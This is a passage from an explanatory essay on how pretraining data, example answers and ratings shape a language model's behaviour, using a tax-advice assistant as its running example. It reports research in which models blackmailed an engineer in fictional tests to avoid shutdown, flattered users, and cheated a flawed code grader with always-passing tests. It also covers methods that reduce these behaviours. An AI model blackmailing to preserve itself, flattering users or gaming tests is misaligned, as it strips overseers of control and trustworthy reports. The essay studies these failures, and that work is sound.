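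But in one experiment, after post-training, the model that had trained on documents about badly behaved AIs chose the bad action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. The paper compares this to the finding that toxic text can make toxicity easier to suppress.

Adding the good documents lowered average scores on seven capability tests from 49% to 45% when they were used throughout training, and to 47% when they were used only in an extra stage at the end. The late version used a tenth as many of these documents and worked nearly as well. After post-training, 15.2% of its choices were bad, compared with 13.2% for the version that used them throughout. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may mean little.

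#### Where safety training has gaps

Anthropic found a similar problem in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in safety training, rather than to post-training that accidentally rewarded such behaviour or training on other tasks that generalised badly. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of chat, but in the tests Claude was using software tools on its own. The researchers think Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in such stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

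Post-training may decide what a model does in the situations it covers, while the corpus has more influence elsewhere. If so, both sides of the dispute are partly right. Post-training probably covers the well-known myth that moving into a higher tax bracket lowers take-home pay. But an assistant's advice about payroll for someone who changes jobs mid-year may still come largely from forums.

### What example answers and ratings change

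Fine-tuning on example answers trains the model to predict each reply token by token, as in pretraining. In the earlier calculation with source weights, thousands of replies in one voice give the persona behind that voice nearly all the weight whenever a user asks a question. If this persona is usually right about tax, many of the model's claims about tax can improve at once, including ones that no example mentions. This won't correct a misconception that careful writers share, so somebody has to notice it and write an example that corrects it.

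Example answers, many of them now written by other models, can also pass on traits that nobody put there on purpose. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) examines three unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini whose only post-training was on example answers. The model expressed negative emotions, got confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. The paper reports that simply deleting the examples that display a trait often works surprisingly poorly.

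Engels and Nanda traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the "teacher", the model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher answer them removed the trait, while deleting the same prompts didn't. They still don't know what in the remaining answers carries the trait. A developer who has a model write tax examples in the commentator's manner may therefore pass on some of that model's habits, even if he checks every example for errors.

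#### The effect of ratings

Ratings change how likely the model is to give one reply instead of another. A common form of reinforcement learning rewards replies that raters prefer and penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. If training works perfectly, the odds of one reply against another become

odds after = odds before × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

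The raters' odds are the share of raters who prefer the first reply divided by the share who prefer the second. In the earlier example, the model gave a probability of 0.31 to the right answer to the bracket question. This table shows how that probability would change with a stronger and a weaker penalty.

| Raters who prefer the right reply | Probability after training, β = 0.5 | Probability after training, β = 0.1 |
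|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.96 | Over 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 44% | 0.22 | 0.04 |

Weakening the penalty lets the ratings move the model further. That helps if most raters recognise the right answer, makes no difference if they are evenly split, and does a lot of harm if they lean slightly the wrong way. Knowing how much pressure post-training applies is therefore not enough to settle the swamping dispute without also knowing what the raters preferred.

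If no rater saw the question, the formula again leaves the probability at 0.31. A real model shares parameters across questions, so training on other questions would probably shift this probability somewhat, in a direction nobody chose.

#### Raters who can't check the answer

Raters could easily prefer the wrong reply. Suppose one rater in five understands tax brackets and always picks the right reply, which is short and plain. The rest can't tell which reply is right, and 70% of them choose the wrong one because it quotes thresholds and sounds as if an accountant wrote it. The wrong reply then wins 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the comparisons, as shown in the last row of the table. About 29% of the raters would have to understand tax brackets for the right reply to win more than half.

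These figures are invented, but there is some related evidence. Terry cites research by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues in which models trained on human ratings learned to cater to users' beliefs, sometimes at the expense of the truth. Automated raters can also misjudge responses. Kutasov and colleagues found that selecting training examples with the model Anthropic used to predict preferences gave worse results than simply checking that Claude had behaved well. They think the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in that setting.

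If raters prefer expert-sounding prose, they would favour the commentator's manner whether or not she was right. That preference would add to biases from earlier stages, since quality filters favour an encyclopaedic style and fine-tuned models absorb somewhat more from formal text. Polished prose that contains an error could therefore have an advantage at all three stages over what the accountant types without capitals.

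### Training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried the most direct remedy for the blackmail problem. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios much like the test, in which Claude had a goal and an unethical way to reach it, then trained Claude on about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well. This lowered the average rate of misbehaviour across three such tests from 22% to 15%.

They then regenerated the answers with an extra instruction, such as one telling Claude to think carefully about its role and operate openly, and removed the instruction before training. Claude's new answers discussed the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the temptation. Training on the best of these sets of answers reduced the rate to about 3%, and a set nearly three times as large reduced it to about 1%.

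Training on cases like those in a blackmail test didn't reduce misbehaviour in broader automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. This training is risky because the test stops detecting a problem that is still there.

A different kind of dataset worked better. In it, Claude advises users who face ethical dilemmas and is never tempted itself. Three million tokens of these conversations matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better in the audit. The most important step in making the dataset was having Claude rewrite each answer with the relevant part of its constitution in view. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

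In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The model also learned the constitution's contents better from plain documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers. The researchers suggest that this is because models usually learn facts from documents, whereas answers containing unfamiliar facts may teach a model that the assistant makes things up.

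For the developer, this suggests keeping the commentator's posts as documents and writing example answers that explain her reasoning. An answer about a promotion would work through the payslip instead of just saying the raise is worth taking. However, Kutasov and colleagues were trying to improve Claude's conduct and didn't test whether explaining reasons also helps with factual misconceptions.

#### How well the improvement carries over

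Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less hopeful, writing from the same company that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect it only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the failure of the test-like scenarios. Even after the constitution training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models that benefited from the new methods, also did this.

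Some evidence points the other way. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods still worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the agents could measure their progress because these failures already had public benchmarks. The commentator's judgement has no such benchmark, so the developer couldn't improve a training method by trial and error in the same way.

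### A habit that spread through ChatGPT

A trait that a developer rewards in only one setting can spread to others. For example, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often.

ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, including "Nerdy", whose system prompt instructed the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. This personality produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy replies as in the rest. OpenAI had trained the personality with a reward for playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher on that reward than replies to the same problem without them.

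OpenAI had applied the reward only to training conversations that used the Nerdy prompt. Yet as mentions of goblins increased in those conversations, they increased by nearly the same proportion in replies without the prompt. The company then found many goblins in the example answers for training GPT-5.5. It explains that the habit can reinforce itself. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful reply that happens to contain a goblin, the model mentions goblins more often, and some of its replies become example answers for later training, which strengthens the habit. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

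OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI also added an instruction to its coding tool. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* quotes the instruction as barring mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI doesn't give figures for a model trained after all the fixes, so it is unclear how well they worked.

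Mentions of goblins are easy to count, which helped OpenAI trace them. If raters reward replies in the commentator's style, her overconfident forecasts could spread in the same way, but searching for a single word wouldn't find them. Her failure to adjust for inflation would be even harder to notice because it is an omission.

### Why the training context matters

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for why some habits spread to a model's other roles and others don't. It suggests that a model has a default persona, which answers when no system prompt specifies another, and that this persona also influences the model in every other role. Training under a prompt close to the default changes the default persona, so the new behaviour spreads. Training under a prompt for a very different character mostly changes that character.

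To test this, they taught two small models four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering users and cheating on coding tasks. They repeated the training under 15 system prompts, which made 120 fine-tuned models. For each one they calculated

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

A high value means the behaviour stayed with its prompt. This tended to happen more with prompts that, before training, moved the model's internal activations further from their default state, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. The goblin behaviour learned under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely.

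Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance on purpose, which gives better evidence than the correlations. They used ordinary web text to train a model to reply under a "playful mentor" prompt just as it would by default, and then taught it to cheat under that prompt. Narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero, so cheating was about as common under other prompts as under that one. For goblins it fell only from 61.9 to 51.3, so the size of the effect depends on the behaviour.

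Earlier training also affects how narrowly a model learns a trait. Flattery learned under prompts other than the default had a narrowness of 20.7 points in a fresh model, but only 7.4 in a model that had first learned to mention goblins under the default prompt. Commercial post-training has many stages, so a trait confined to a role in one stage may spread beyond it in the next.

The goblin habit stayed mostly with the playful prompt in these experiments, whereas at OpenAI it spread. Perhaps the reuse of replies as general training data or the model's longer training history made the difference. Zhao and colleagues also tested the theory only with system prompts, and they leave open whether a document can act as a context in the same way. This matters for the developer because the commentator's posts have no system prompt.

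### Ways to limit the spread

Inoculation prompting means asking for the unwanted trait during training so that it doesn't become the default. If a developer fine-tunes a model on sarcastic answers with a prompt that says "be sarcastic", the prompt already accounts for the sarcasm, so training does less to make the model sarcastic in general. The developer then leaves the prompt out when people use the model. In Slocum's experiments, the instruction to pretend prevented belief in a similar way. Tice and colleagues count inoculation prompting among the best current defences against emergent misalignment, which their own method of adding good documents to pretraining didn't prevent.

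Zhao and colleagues propose a different method, persona-preserving regularisation. While the model trains under one prompt, they also penalise it for changing its replies under the default prompt:

total loss = loss on the task + D(original model, trained model)

D measures how far the two models' probabilities differ when both use the default prompt. Qwen3-4B was trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Without the penalty, it also mentioned them in 39.4% of replies under other prompts. The penalty cut this to 4.5% without weakening the habit under the training prompt. Mixing the original model's default replies into the training data worked equally well. It was less effective for Llama-3.1-8B, whose cheating under other prompts fell from 87.1% to 24.5%.

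They also compared the methods in reinforcement learning on programming problems. A flaw in the grader let a model pass by writing its own test that always succeeded. The table shows how often the models solved the problems and how often they cheated.

| Method | Solved, training prompt (%) | Cheated, training prompt (%) | Cheated, default prompt (%) | Cheated, prompt forbidding it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
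| No training | 38.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.4 | 49.8 | 41.8 | 53.6 |
| Penalty for any change | 40.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1 | 42.7 | 23.3 | 39.1 |
| Persona-preserving penalty | 44.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Inoculation prompting reduced cheating only partly and lost most of the improvement in solving problems. One reason may be that prompting the model to cheat helps it discover the flaw, which wouldn't be an issue when it learns from fixed example answers. The results also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points for inoculation under the default prompt. The inventors of the rival method ran this test on one small model and one kind of cheating, so it isn't strong evidence against inoculation in general.

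Neither method automatically separates the commentator's expertise from her faults. Inoculation requires the developer to name the trait he doesn't want, so he can ask for sarcasm or overconfident forecasts but not for a blind spot he hasn't noticed. The persona-preserving penalty doesn't require him to name anything, but when fine-tuning on examples it could also keep her knowledge out of the default assistant. The penalty suits a developer who wants a separate mode that answers as she would, but if he wants every user to benefit from her judgement, some of the change has to spread to the default assistant.

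### Testing before and after training

The developer should write his test questions before training and keep them out of the training data. He needs to put them to the original model, the trained model and a control given the same amount of training on neutral text. Without the control, he could blame the posts for changes that any further training would have caused.

| Kind of test | Example | What it could reveal |
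|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Can moving into a higher tax bracket reduce take-home pay? | The model states the myth |
| Indirect question | Why do some workers avoid overtime near the end of the tax year? | It takes the myth for granted |
| Decision | Draft a reply to an employee who wants to refuse a bonus | It acts on the myth |
| Unrelated topic | Should courts give longer sentences for burglary? | The commentator's politics have spread |
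| Conversation with a mistaken user | A user plans to stop a prescribed medicine | It has become less willing to correct people |

As the capital-city game showed, a model that passes one row may fail another. The wording can also affect the result. Tice and colleagues asked each question in eight formats, using four wordings and both orders of the two options. The developer should also repeat the tests under several system prompts, since the model that learned to cheat did so most of the time even when the prompt forbade it.

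A developer who records only a model's most likely answer could miss changes in the probabilities of its other answers. Terry chose nine political questions in advance, asked for ratings from 0 to 9, and recorded the probabilities of the five most likely replies. On eight of the nine questions, the original model put more than 95% on a single number. After training on sports teams, the models spread their probabilities more widely. They sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, where the original had almost always given 9.

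Reading the model's written reasoning is becoming a weaker check. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model could therefore rely on the bracket myth without mentioning it.

Finding rare errors takes many test questions. If the assistant gives 100 independent replies and none repeats the myth, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean a lot of bad advice from a popular assistant. The developer should also run the tests after every stage of post-training, because a later stage can hide an error or spread a habit that had been confined to one role.

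If the assistant fails, he would do better to train it on explanations of how tax works and then test it with questions that are new to both him and the model. Adding the failed questions to the training data would probably fix those answers, but he could no longer use the questions to find out whether the assistant still repeats the myth.
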